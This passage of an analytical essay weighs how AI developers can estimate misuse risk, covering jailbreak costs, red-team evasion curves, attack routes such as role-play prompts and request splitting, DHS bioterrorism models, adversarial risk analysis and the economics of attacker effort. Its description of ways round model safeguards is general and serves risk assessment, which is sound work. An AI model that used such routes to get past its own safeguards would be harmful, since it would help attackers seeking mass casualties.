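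The method works best when causing harm takes weeks of repeated questions, since each question adds delay and the developer has time to react. It works badly when a few answers are enough, or when an attack follows within days of a jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave those fast threats, which probably include many cyberattacks, as an open problem.

Dangers with many routes to harm are also difficult to test, because a list of test requests can miss the route an attacker takes. The suggested remedy is to test the easiest tasks, as Goemans and colleagues do first, or tasks close to innocent uses, such as simple malware. The developer must then provide evidence that people who can't get help with these tasks can't get help with anything worse.

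The method also does not measure protection outside the model. A government that secures its power grid lowers the deaths per successful attack, but jailbreaking the model takes just as long. The same equations can include this protection as a smaller d or a lower success curve, but somebody else has to estimate those values.

The novices' budget of up to $30,000 may be enough to find a jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers found no universal jailbreak on the two strongest models below an estimated $14,000. A novice with the full budget could spend more than twice that amount. But the figure is a lower bound, so the true cost could be far higher, or there may be no universal jailbreak that those methods can find. The calculation leaves out better-funded or more expert attackers.

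The model measures effort in days, which doesn't account well for money. Someone with $20,000 and a free weekend may buy in an afternoon what a poorer person would need a month to find. The developer partly allows for this by giving red-teamers a cash budget and letting them buy jailbreaks as novices could. The model's f(t) still assumes an answer to the empirical question of how far time and expense deter real attackers.

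### A later model with no safeguards in it

Seven months after the safety case, Murray and colleagues published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, based on almost the opposite assumptions. Clymer and colleagues let AI change only the time an attacker needs, while Murray and colleagues let it change every factor in the risk. They also assume that every attacker has full access to the AI system's dangerous abilities, because determined people could get past most safeguards at the time. In the notation above, they estimate R_open − R_none.

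Only one of the nine scenarios, in which a gang attacks small firms with ransomware, has estimates from both human experts and language models playing experts. The humans' estimates of the increase in risk were much larger than the language models', in some cases more than ten times as large.

Murray and colleagues suggest that future versions multiply the risk by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access. In the invented example, multiplying the uplift by a probability of 37.5% would give 156 deaths a year, the same as safeguards that double the time. The total is the same whether a minority of attackers get everything and the rest get nothing, or everyone gets through slowly. A red team can distinguish these cases by checking whether its members' evasion curves bunch together or split into two groups.

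*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* includes a factor of this kind and works backwards from a limit on harm to the access a developer can allow. For hacking by a model at the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it estimates that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under open public access to keep expected added damage below a billion dollars a year. The authors calculated this figure from their own rough guesses and offer it as a target for auditors to test. The safety case can set targets the same way. With a limit of 100 added deaths a year, the developer in the invented example would have to show that its safeguards make an attacker's work take just over two and a half times as long.

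## Whether a thinking attacker can be given a probability

In the uplift model, experts supply the number of attempts per year, and that number stays fixed whatever the developer does afterwards. Real attackers follow the news and change their plans, so some risk analysts doubt that anyone can put a useful number on what they will do. American analysts argued about this well before the question arose for AI. After September 2001, the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to decide which kinds of terrorist attack to prepare for, and it turned to methods that engineers had developed for nuclear reactors.

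### A probability for every decision

In 2006, DHS produced a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the expected deaths from terrorist attacks using them. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* describes the model as an event tree, a diagram that branches at each event into the possible outcomes and gives each branch a probability. The tree had 17 stages, starting with how often a terrorist group would begin an attack, continuing through the choice of target, agent and production method, and ending with whether anyone would detect the release. At five stages, the authorities could intercept or detect the attack. The other twelve depended on the terrorists, and the model treated each of their decisions as a random event with a probability supplied by experts.

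DHS had asked the National Research Council, part of the same National Academies, to review the model. In its 2008 report, the council advised DHS not to base decisions on the model until its faults were corrected. The faults included mathematical errors and needless complexity. DHS had also scaled the results so that the risks of all 28 agents summed to 1. Readers could see that one agent was twice as dangerous as another, but not whether either would kill ten people or ten thousand, so they couldn't have compared the results with a limit such as T.

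The council objected mainly to how the model handled terrorists' choices. The experts based their probabilities on past events, but terrorists plan ahead and adjust their tactics to any weakness they notice. The probability that they choose a particular course therefore "should be an output of analysis, not an input". An analyst should describe what the terrorists want and what they can see, then work out what they would do. The council still thought probability was well suited to the job. In one of the three alternative models it offered, the defender invests in visible defences, the attacker responds to them, and the defender then deals with the attack using those defences.

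DHS (2008) rejected much of this in a reply to a draft of the report. Intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decisions before giving their probabilities, so DHS thought the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent opponent. Stephen Pollock, a member of the council's committee, had argued at a 2007 meeting that this was possible. DHS added that a simpler analysis it had run in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the rankings, and that the officials who used the results wanted only relative risks.

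DHS also criticized the alternatives, which assumed a terrorist who wants to do as much damage as possible and knows which early choices will lead to it. DHS called this worst-case planning. The US government had spent a decade modelling biological attacks and still couldn't always predict their consequences, and terrorists would presumably do worse. A realistic model would have to use the damage terrorists *expect* from each choice, and nobody had data on that.

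This is a strong objection to the council's models, since an attacker who always finds the best move is as much of a guess as a table of probabilities. The defence of DHS's own model is weaker, because an expert's estimate of how a terrorist would act, however carefully made, applies only to the defences the expert had in mind. To compare other defences, DHS has to ask the expert again for each one.

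### Two routes and a fixed forecast

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Attackers can get a dangerous answer out of a model by route A, such as a role-play prompt, or route B, such as splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces. Each route succeeds half the time, and each success causes 100 units of harm. In the past, 90% of attacks used route A.

The developer can afford one of two improvements. It can harden A, which cuts that route's success rate to 10%, or partly harden both, which cuts each to 30%. A fixed forecast assumes that 90% of attacks will go on using A. It puts the harm per attack after hardening A at

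0.9 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 14

| Defence | Harm per attack, fixed forecast | Harm per attack if everyone picks the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 |
| Harden A | 14 | 50 |
| Partly harden both | 30 | 30 |

The forecast favours hardening A. If attackers then switch to B, the developer has spent its budget and the harm is still 50. Partly hardening both would have reduced the harm to 30 whichever one they attacked.

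Suppose only a share s of the people who used to take route A move to B once A is hard. The harm per attack is then 14 + 36s, which exceeds 30 when s is above about 44%. So hardening A is the right choice only if fewer than that switch. We can't determine s from the record of past attacks, because both routes were equally easy when those attackers chose between them.

The fixed forecast is a version of a formula that DHS and others used to set priorities, in which risk equals threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objected that the formula's numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that the risks it gives for separate targets can't just be added up, and that a list of scores doesn't show how best to divide a budget. The formula also leaves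 out correlations between its terms.

Correlations matter because attackers create them. Suppose a guard is away on half of all days, and an attack succeeds 90% of the time on those days and 10% on the others. Average vulnerability is 50%. If attacks happen on half of all days, multiplying the averages gives a success on 25% of days. But an attacker who watches the guard will attack only on the days the guard is away, and will succeed on 45% of days. With T for threat and V for vulnerability (this T is not the limit on yearly harm), the general relation is

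E[T · V] = E[T] · E[V] + Cov(T, V)

where E is an average and the last term, the covariance, measures how far attacks cluster on the vulnerable days. Here it is 0.20, the difference between 45% and 25%. The product formula does give the right answer if V means the chance of success on the days the attacker actually chooses. An analyst then has to know how the attacker chooses, which is the information the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

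### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Brown and Cox (2011) went further in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had sat on the council's committee. The paper criticised a 2010 defence of probabilistic methods by Barry Ezell and four co-authors, including Steve Bennett, who had managed the DHS assessment.

Ezell and his co-authors argued that terrorism risk analysis was a young field in which no single method was likely to be enough. They saw a place for event trees alongside decision trees and game theory, and they considered expected harm a useful first indicator of risk. They held that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and saw no fundamental difference in this respect between a terrorist and an earthquake. This fits Kaplan and Garrick's idea of probability as a degree of confidence.

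Brown and Cox replied that an attacker, unlike an earthquake, can respond to the risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, which are presumably hard to carry out, and so choose the third. The ranking would then be wrong because the attacker had seen it. Another attacker, unsure what will work, might try whatever the experts consider most likely to succeed. Their prediction would then come true even if they had ranked the attacks at random.

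Keeping the assessment secret prevents this but doesn't stop attackers from doing their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the toll of either to 200,000. An analyst who assumes that the attacker knows only these odds will predict plan B and recommend protecting heavily against it.

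Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60% chance that it will, in which case they use it. Otherwise they fall back on A, which still has a 30% chance of working. Defending only against B saves an expected 540,000 lives, and defending lightly against both saves 576,000. The table shows expected deaths for three levels of research, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures. In the last row, the attacker uses A if both plans would work and doesn't attack if neither would.

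| What the attacker can find out | Chance of an attack by A | Chance of an attack by B | Deaths if the defender protects heavily against B | Deaths if the defender protects lightly against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The defender's opinion of the two plans is the same in every row. Only the attacker's research differs, and that changes which defence is better. If the defender doesn't know which research is possible, Brown and Cox advise keeping all the probabilities that fit the known facts, called an ambiguity set, and choosing the defence whose largest expected loss across that set is smallest. This is one of several rules for deciding without a trusted distribution, and here it means protecting against both plans.

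In their example, letting the attacker research both plans reduces the number of attacks but raises the chance of a successful attack, the kind that kills people, from 60% to 72%. This counts against their suggestion that better informed attackers may be less of a threat because they call off attacks that would fail.

In another of their examples, the defender has records of two types of attack but doesn't know that some of the attackers were elite and the rest ordinary.

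| | Successes by type A | Successes by type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Each group of attackers succeeds about twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. Type A attacks are still four times as likely to succeed overall, because elite attackers nearly always chose them. The defender looks only at the totals and strengthens its defences against type A. If this pushes elite attackers towards type B, their success rate will nearly double. Eleven attacks is a small sample, but Brown and Cox need only show that such a reversal can happen. A developer who counts successful jailbreaks without knowing who was behind them could make the same mistake.

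Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts can't take account of facts that only the terrorists have, and that a toy example is enough to refute a general claim.

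It shows that the formula can mislead, but not how often it does. For that, Brown and Cox relied on evidence about experts. They cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 finding that expert forecasts of political events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. They also quoted an evaluation of a US military system for predicting crises, which found that a crude model could come close to the target of 80% accuracy using little more than each country's recent past, although such a model misses every new conflict. Tetlock's later forecasting tournaments were more encouraging. They identified people, now called superforecasters, who consistently beat chance and most other participants, though mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

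Ezell and his co-authors are right that an analyst can hold a probability for any uncertain event, including a terrorist's decision. Brown and Cox's own example depends on this, since the 60% and 40% in the second row are ordinary probabilities, which the defender can work out after asking what the attacker might learn. The example does rule out a probability that stays the same when the defence changes or the attacker learns something new. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a roughly similar position. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as suitable components of risk but did not require multiplying them, and it cited Cox on pitfalls that sometimes invalidate the results.

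### Putting the probability on aims and beliefs

The repair is to model the attacker's choice. Cox recommended models with two levels, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks a defence with those responses in mind. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied markets where one firm moves first and another reacts. If d is a defence and a is an attack,

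a*(d) = the attack a with the highest value of U(a, d)

d* = the defence d with the lowest value of L(d, a*(d))

U is the attack's value to the attacker, and L is the defender's loss. In the two-route example, the developer has 40 percentage points of protection to divide between A and B. If attackers want only to cause harm and can see the defences, they will take the easier route, so the best division leaves both at 30%.

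Some defences can't be divided between targets, but they can be randomised. For example, a guard might be able to protect only one of two routes each day, cutting an attack's chance of success on that route from 50% to 10%. If the guard chooses the route by tossing a coin each morning, attackers who know about the coin but not how it landed have an average success rate of 30% on either route. Los Angeles International Airport began using software based on this idea in 2007 to randomise its vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols. The method is consistent with Kerckhoffs's rule, because the attacker can know the whole policy except that day's result.

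A security game still needs a value for U. If the analyst assumes that attackers want exactly what the defender fears, the game produces a worst-case analysis over routes, which is what DHS complained about. Other versions allow for several types of attacker with different aims. The analyst then has to estimate how common each type is, so the result still depends on a guess about attacker classes.

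David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks (2009) proposed a method, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis*, that makes these guesses openly. The defender writes down the attacker's decision as the attacker might see it, with the options, the perceived chance that each will succeed, and the value of success. The defender doesn't know these numbers, so each gets a probability distribution. A computer then draws thousands of imaginary attackers from the distributions and finds the best move for each one against a given defence. The share who choose attack a is the defender's probability for it:

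P(a | d) = the share of simulated attackers whose best response to d is a

The defender repeats this for every defence and picks the one with the lowest expected loss,

Σₐ P(a | d) · L(d, a)

so the probability of an attack is now an output, as the council wanted. It also deals with DHS's objection, because the simulated attackers can be wrong about what will work.

In the two-route example, suppose each person who used route A will switch to B only if B's chance of success is at least c percentage points higher. Hardening A makes B's chance 40 points higher. Whether the developer should harden A alone or both routes then depends on how large c can be, which nobody has measured. If the developer thinks c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, it expects 40% of these people to switch. The expected harm per attack is 14 + 36 × 0.4, or 28.4, and hardening A alone is slightly better.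 If c runs only from 0 to 80, the developer expects half to switch, the expected harm is 32, and hardening both is better.

Attackers' beliefs matter just as much. If only half of attackers notice that A has become harder, the figure falls from 32 to 23. But most people will notice fairly quickly when a public chatbot refuses to answer.

The method has a further difficulty when attackers can't see the defence and have to guess it. They may try to work out what the defender expects them to do, while the defender may try to work out what they think it expects, and so on without end. An analyst has to stop, usually after a step or two, and assign a probability to whatever is still uncertain.

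Modelling how attackers choose between routes doesn't predict how many people will attack. The analyst can add "do nothing" and "use another company's model" to the attacker's options, but must then estimate how much people would have to want mass deaths before they preferred to act. A safety case that limits expected harm per year therefore still needs an estimate of n, the number of attackers. That estimate may be steadier than one for a single route, since someone who switches from route A to route B still counts as one attacker.

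### Asking forecasters about AI and epidemics

People now get such overall numbers for AI mainly by asking experts and superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then re-estimated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a specified ability, and for others in which governments and companies had taken precautions.

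The median expert put the baseline risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of experts on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts' medians correspond to at least 300 and 1,500 expected deaths a year.

Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' 1.5% was therefore roughly what they would have said about the present had they known how good the models were.

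The institute's summary gives confidence intervals for the median, which measure how precisely the sample fixes the middle opinion, not how widely individual experts disagree. A later survey from the institute shows that the disagreement is large. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that an outbreak in 2028 would cause at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more. For an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, those two probabilities imply 5 and 1,000 expected deaths a year.

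An expected-harm calculation that gives each forecaster equal weight should also use the average rather than the median. Three forecasters who say 0.005%, 0.3% and 1% have a median of 0.3% and an average of 0.435%. Adding a fourth who says 10% would raise the average to about 2.8% but the median only to 0.65%. The average reflects how alarmed the most alarmed experts are, which the median does not, but it may depend largely on one or two people.

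Parry and colleagues could check part of their forecasters' reasoning against an experiment. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, had given 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025, some of which had their biological safeguards removed. The table shows the percentage who completed all three core tasks, beside the median forecasts.

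| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |

The two actual results did not differ significantly, so the trial found no sign of the help most forecasters had expected. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though there were only 17 virologists. In the 2025 study, forecasters had expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a written virology test, but here they overestimated how much it would help novices with lab work. Experts evidently err in both directions, so simply raising or lowering all their forecasts would not correct them.

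Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices with language models succeeded and 5% of those without them did, they gave a median of 0.7%. Their estimates also moved closer together, partly because they had seen one another's forecasts, so the convergence doesn't show that the estimates are right.

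The laboratory forecasts could be checked within months, but a single year without an epidemic would hardly help anyone choose between 0.3% and 1.5%. Parry and colleagues' survey also counts laboratory accidents as "human-caused", so a developer who used the 0.3% as an estimate of how often attackers will succeed would be counting leaks as attacks.

These surveys avoid one fault of the DHS model, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked for separate forecasts with and without particular defences. The median expert in the 2025 study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The figure was 0.4% with safeguards against jailbreaks on closed models and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. A forecaster giving the second number can allow for attackers who look for a way round the defences. But the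 drop combines people who would try and fail with people who would decide it wasn't worth trying, and the medians don't show how many of each the experts expected.

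## Whether cost deters attackers

People who decide that an attack isn't worth the trouble don't show up in crime statistics, but security economists have found ways to study the attacks they pass up. Nearly all of this evidence is about criminals who want money. It suggests that they ignore most of the attacks open to them, which supports the risk analyst's case, but someone who wants mass deaths may not weigh the effort and reward in the same way.

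### Why most possible attacks never happen

In the traditional picture of security, one attacker tries everything against one target until something works. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that this can't describe an internet with two billion users. Even if there were two million attackers, each would have a thousand users to deal with. An attacker who wants money also needs the average gain from an attack, counting the failures, to exceed the cost:

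E[G] > C

Here G is the gain and C is the cost, which includes finding victims and turning stolen data into money. Turning the data into money is hard because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. A thief with a stolen password therefore needs a "money mule", a person who receives the transfer and sends the money on by a method that can't be reversed. Each mule can handle only one or two transfers. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

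Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, use the same condition to explain how so many people get away with bad passwords. They imagine a user who has $100 in the bank and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose 1% of users do this, 1% have a dog's name that a program can find online, and 1% have a bank username that a program can find. An attacker who researches a million users then gets into one account. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, each can expect about $1, so the attack pays only if the research costs less than a ten-thousandth of a cent per person. The dog owner is safe because too few other people use their dog's name as a password to make the research worthwhile.

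These figures are assumptions in a model, not data from a survey of crimes. The model also has an exception. Florêncio and Herley accept that a person whom an attacker has singled out can't neglect any defence, because the attacker will look for their weakest point. A popular AI model is in the same position, because attackers don't have to search a million models for a badly protected one, and the safeguards on other models don't hide its weaknesses. The effort of finding a jailbreak can still deter an attacker, but only if it outweighs what the jailbreak is worth to them.

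The effort of persuading victims may explain why email scammers so often mention Nigeria. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at a website that catalogues emails promising a fortune to anyone who first pays a fee. Of these emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the country is notorious for this scam. Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence. An implausible story puts off people who would recognize the scam later, so the scammer doesn't waste time on them.

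Suppose a share v of people would eventually pay, each of them brings a net profit of G, and each failure costs C. Working through everybody is profitable only if

v > C / (G + C)

Suppose a scammer gains $2,000 from each victim and loses $100 on each target who doesn't pay. With these invented figures, the scam is profitable only if more than 4.8% of targets fall for it. Far fewer do, so the scammer needs a way to screen out people who won't pay. In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Cormac Herley argues that mentioning Nigeria does this by putting off all but the most gullible. Potential victims who are hard to tell apart from everyone else mostly escape. In some of his calculations, making potential victims ten times rarer cuts the number the attacker finds by a factor of a thousand. Herley reports that 51% of the scam emails in one collection mentioned Nigeria, which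 fits his explanation, but he had no records of scammers' profits with which to test it.

### Attackers who keep using old tools

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) used much better data. The security company Symantec had recorded attacks on more than a million computers, some for up to three years. The paper arranged these records into 2.3 million observations, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on similar machines, to measure how long attackers kept using one software flaw before turning to another.

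To attack through a flaw, someone has to write an exploit, a piece of code that takes advantage of it. In the model, this is a large one-off cost, while running an existing exploit costs little. In simplified form, a new exploit is worth writing if

r · m / (w + δ) > C

where m is the number of additional machines it can reach, r is the daily revenue from each, w is the rate at which owners fix the flaw, and δ is how heavily the attacker discounts later income. With 100,000 additional machines, a cent a day from each, and w and δ adding up to 1% a day, the exploit is worth writing if it costs less than $100,000. If the attacker can already break into the same version of the program, m is zero and a second exploit earns nothing extra.

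The records broadly fitted these predictions. Attackers mostly used one exploit per version of a program and favoured flaws that were easy to exploit. They were also slow to change exploits. Until about 800 days had passed, a second attack was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one. Even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% used the same exploit.

An apparent exception involved two flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer. Attackers used both, although one should have been enough. The published exploit for one was essentially the exploit for the other with its code rearranged and its variables renamed, so writing it took almost no effort. Allodi and colleagues note that their model turns back into the traditional all-powerful attacker when the cost of new exploits falls to zero, and this case is a small example.

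The study's equations explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines attackers hit. A shortage of people able to write exploits could produce a similar pattern even if attackers were not lazy. The study covers criminals who attack in bulk, not the specialised groups that pick a few valuable targets and may prepare an attack nobody has seen before. The data also include only attacks that Symantec recognised, which probably leaves out some of the most skilled ones.

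If attackers care about cost, the price of an exploit should give some indication of how strong the defence is. In 2019 the exploit broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Herley's 2016 paper reports that criminals could buy access to a thousand infected computers in rich countries for between $100 and $180. Allodi (2018), in *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, infiltrated a Russian criminal market because the economic factors behind attackers' decisions had not been measured.

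The price of an attack can mislead defenders about how hard it was to develop, though. Someone who spends $100,000 developing an exploit can rent it to 200 attackers for $500 each, so each pays far less than it cost to develop. Prices also depend on demand, so a jailbreak for biological weapons might sell cheaply because hardly anybody wants one, however hard it was to find. The search costs that Timm and colleagues measured avoid this problem because they don't depend on buyers.

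The latest figures on software flaws are consistent with attackers being selective. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI, but the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

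But if the share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, attackers use 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with at most 700 the year before. The share is also unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, does not calculate it, because part of the rise in recorded flaws came from more organisations gaining the right to register them.

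### From hijacking to kidnapping

When one kind of attack becomes harder, attackers may switch to another. The best-known evidence comes from American airports, which installed metal detectors in 1973. An early study by the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined what happened to other kinds of attack.

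One study used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. It predicted each type of attack from the recent levels of all types, then checked whether the numbers shifted when a new policy began. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and incidents involving diplomats, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that terrorists replaced hijackings roughly one for one with other complex operations such as kidnappings. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges but increased assassinations in the long run. The Reagan administration's tougher laws and its 1986 raid on Libya had no noticeable long-term effect on attacks against American interests.

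The detectors may not have caused all of this, because the United States and Cuba signed an agreement against hijackers in February 1973, at about the time the detectors arrived. According to a summary of a systematic review, published by Public Safety Canada, detectors reduce hijackings but attackers may switch to other methods, and there are almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

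Someone who meets a refusal from one AI model can similarly try another. Suppose a safeguard would prevent harm B if nobody switched. If a share s of the attackers it stops go to another model, which is k times as useful to them, then

harm prevented = B · (1 − s · k)

In the hypothetical uplift example, safeguards that doubled an attacker's working time saved 260 lives a year. If 70% of the attackers who accounted for that saving switched to a model that was 80% as useful, the safeguards would save only 114 lives a year. The developer would still see the full fall in misuse in its own records, just as an airport that counted only hijackings would miss a shift to kidnapping.

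Other developers' decisions therefore affect how useful a safeguard is. Suppose two models are equally capable and switching between them is effortless. Safeguards prevent all of B if both models have them, but none of it if only one does, because attackers will use the other. A developer that considers only the effect of protecting its own model will conclude that its safeguards are pointless, and so will its competitor. The argument for safeguards is strongest for the developer with the most capable model, because k is lowest there. Nobody appears to have measured s for people an AI model has refused.

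Forcing attackers to switch methods can also be worthwhile even if the number of attacks stays the same. A kidnapping, for example, usually endangers fewer people than an airliner hijacking. If a model's safeguards push an attacker towards a weaker model, the attacker may fail. But if the attacker switches to a downloaded model, the first model's developer can no longer see what they are doing.

### From crime to catastrophe

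Herley says his economic argument stops working if the gain from an attack is infinite or its cost is zero, because every attack is then worth making and the defender can't safely ignore any hole. In his 2012 paper, he makes the same exception for an attacker with infinite resources who places infinite value on every victim. He argues that financial criminals never reach these extremes, and he leaves attackers with other motives to future research.

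A person who wants mass deaths may come close to Herley's exception. If p is the chance of success and V is how much success is worth to them, they will go ahead when

p · V > C

Someone prepared to give their savings and their life for a successful attack places such a high value, V, on success that doubling the cost may not deter them. They also need to succeed only once and can go bankrupt doing it, whereas a criminal business has to keep covering its costs. Profit doesn't explain Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attacks or the 2001 anthrax letters. Such attackers are so rare that millions of records of ordinary cybercrime contain almost no information about them.

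The terrorists Enders and Sandler studied did have political aims, but their behaviour doesn't settle whether cost deters attackers. Someone willing to sacrifice anything for success would still choose the method most likely to work, so they too would give up hijacking when metal detectors arrived. The study is good evidence that cost changes how terrorists attack, but a one-for-one switch to other attacks suggests that in this case it mostly didn't deter them from attacking at all.

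Risk analysts can reply that unlimited desire doesn't bring unlimited means. A fanatic with 1,000 free hours can't complete a plan that takes 3,000, however much they want it to work. A safeguard can therefore stop fanatics without discouraging them, if it makes the plan require more than they have. Judging whether it will do so requires information about how much time, money and skill such people have. The same kind of information is needed for the uplift model's spread of time investments, and data on profit-seeking criminals can't supply it.

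Delay also gives other people more time to discover a plot. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that the police, a supplier or a worried relative discovers it. A six-month plot then has an 83% chance of staying hidden, and a two-year plot has a 48% chance. A safeguard that stretches the work from six months to two years would therefore stop about two in five of the plots that would otherwise have stayed hidden, even if every attacker were willing to wait.

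The 3% is invented, and the true figure depends heavily on what the attacker does while waiting. Questioning a downloaded model at home attracts very little attention compared with buying equipment or recruiting helpers. On a monitored service, each failed jailbreak gives the developer another chance to spot the user, so the same month of delay is riskier there.

These replies support a narrower claim than the crime data do. For fraud, a developer that makes misuse harder can reasonably expect fewer attempts, which lowers n in the probability-weighted sum, and a lower chance that each attempt succeeds. For mass-casualty attacks, the developer should count only the lower chance of success and leave n unchanged, unless it has separate evidence that such attackers give up.

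### When AI makes attacks cheaper

AI moves ordinary crime closer to Herley's other exception, in which attacks cost nothing. Schneier and Raghavan (2023) argued in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* that the labour of persuading victims limited scams, and that language models would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands at once. In the invented scam above, cutting the cost of a failed conversation from $100 to $1 lowers the share of people who must fall for it from 4.8% to 0.05%. Scammers could then afford to tell a more believable story and reply to everyone who answers.

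Defenders can use the same technology to waste scammers' time, as Herley suggested in 2012. SC Media's *Black Hat, Phishing, AI benefits/risks* describes a 2026 project in which AI personas posed as victims. The researchers tracked more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted seven or eight days on average. Conversations that long take up a lot of a human scammer's time, but they would take almost none if the scammer also used a model to write the messages.

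Falling costs don't make every possible attack profitable, because they fall for rival criminals too. In the dog's-name example, cheaper research would attract more attackers to the same $100, who would have to split it. This competition doesn't protect against people who want deaths, because rivals don't reduce what they gain.

For software, AI has so far cut the cost of finding flaws more clearly than the cost of using them. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported this view from a VulnCheck researcher in July. But attackers are busier as well. Greig (2026), in The Record, summarises Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which counted 141 flaws both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. That is a monthly rate about two thirds higher. (Google's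 count is much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two can't be combined.)

Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a security update to work out which flaw the update fixed. This is often easier than discovering a new flaw, because the software's maker has already found this one, and the resulting attack works on every machine without the update. An attacker who wanted to avoid work would choose the same method.

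Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes a November 2026 case in which attackers targeted decoy copies of a medical records program that VulnCheck had set up in seven countries. More than 100 flaws in the program were published that month. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, using only eight flaws, two of which dated from earlier in the year. The attackers were therefore still selective, as the work-averse model predicts, but they began using five of the flaws within 24 hours of their registration, whereas the model predicts that mass attackers will wait for months. The case covers one product, and Baines doesn't establish that the attackers used AI, but it suggests that relying on the old delays is unsafe.

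Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in a May 2025 assessment that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

Easily generated text can also hinder attackers. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 published exploits and write-ups by mid-August. AI had increased the volume, but fake exploits were common for prominent flaws, and the usual reason for rejecting a submission was that it contained no exploit code. An attacker looking for a working exploit has to sort through the same worthless material, though a skilled one can presumably do it quickly.

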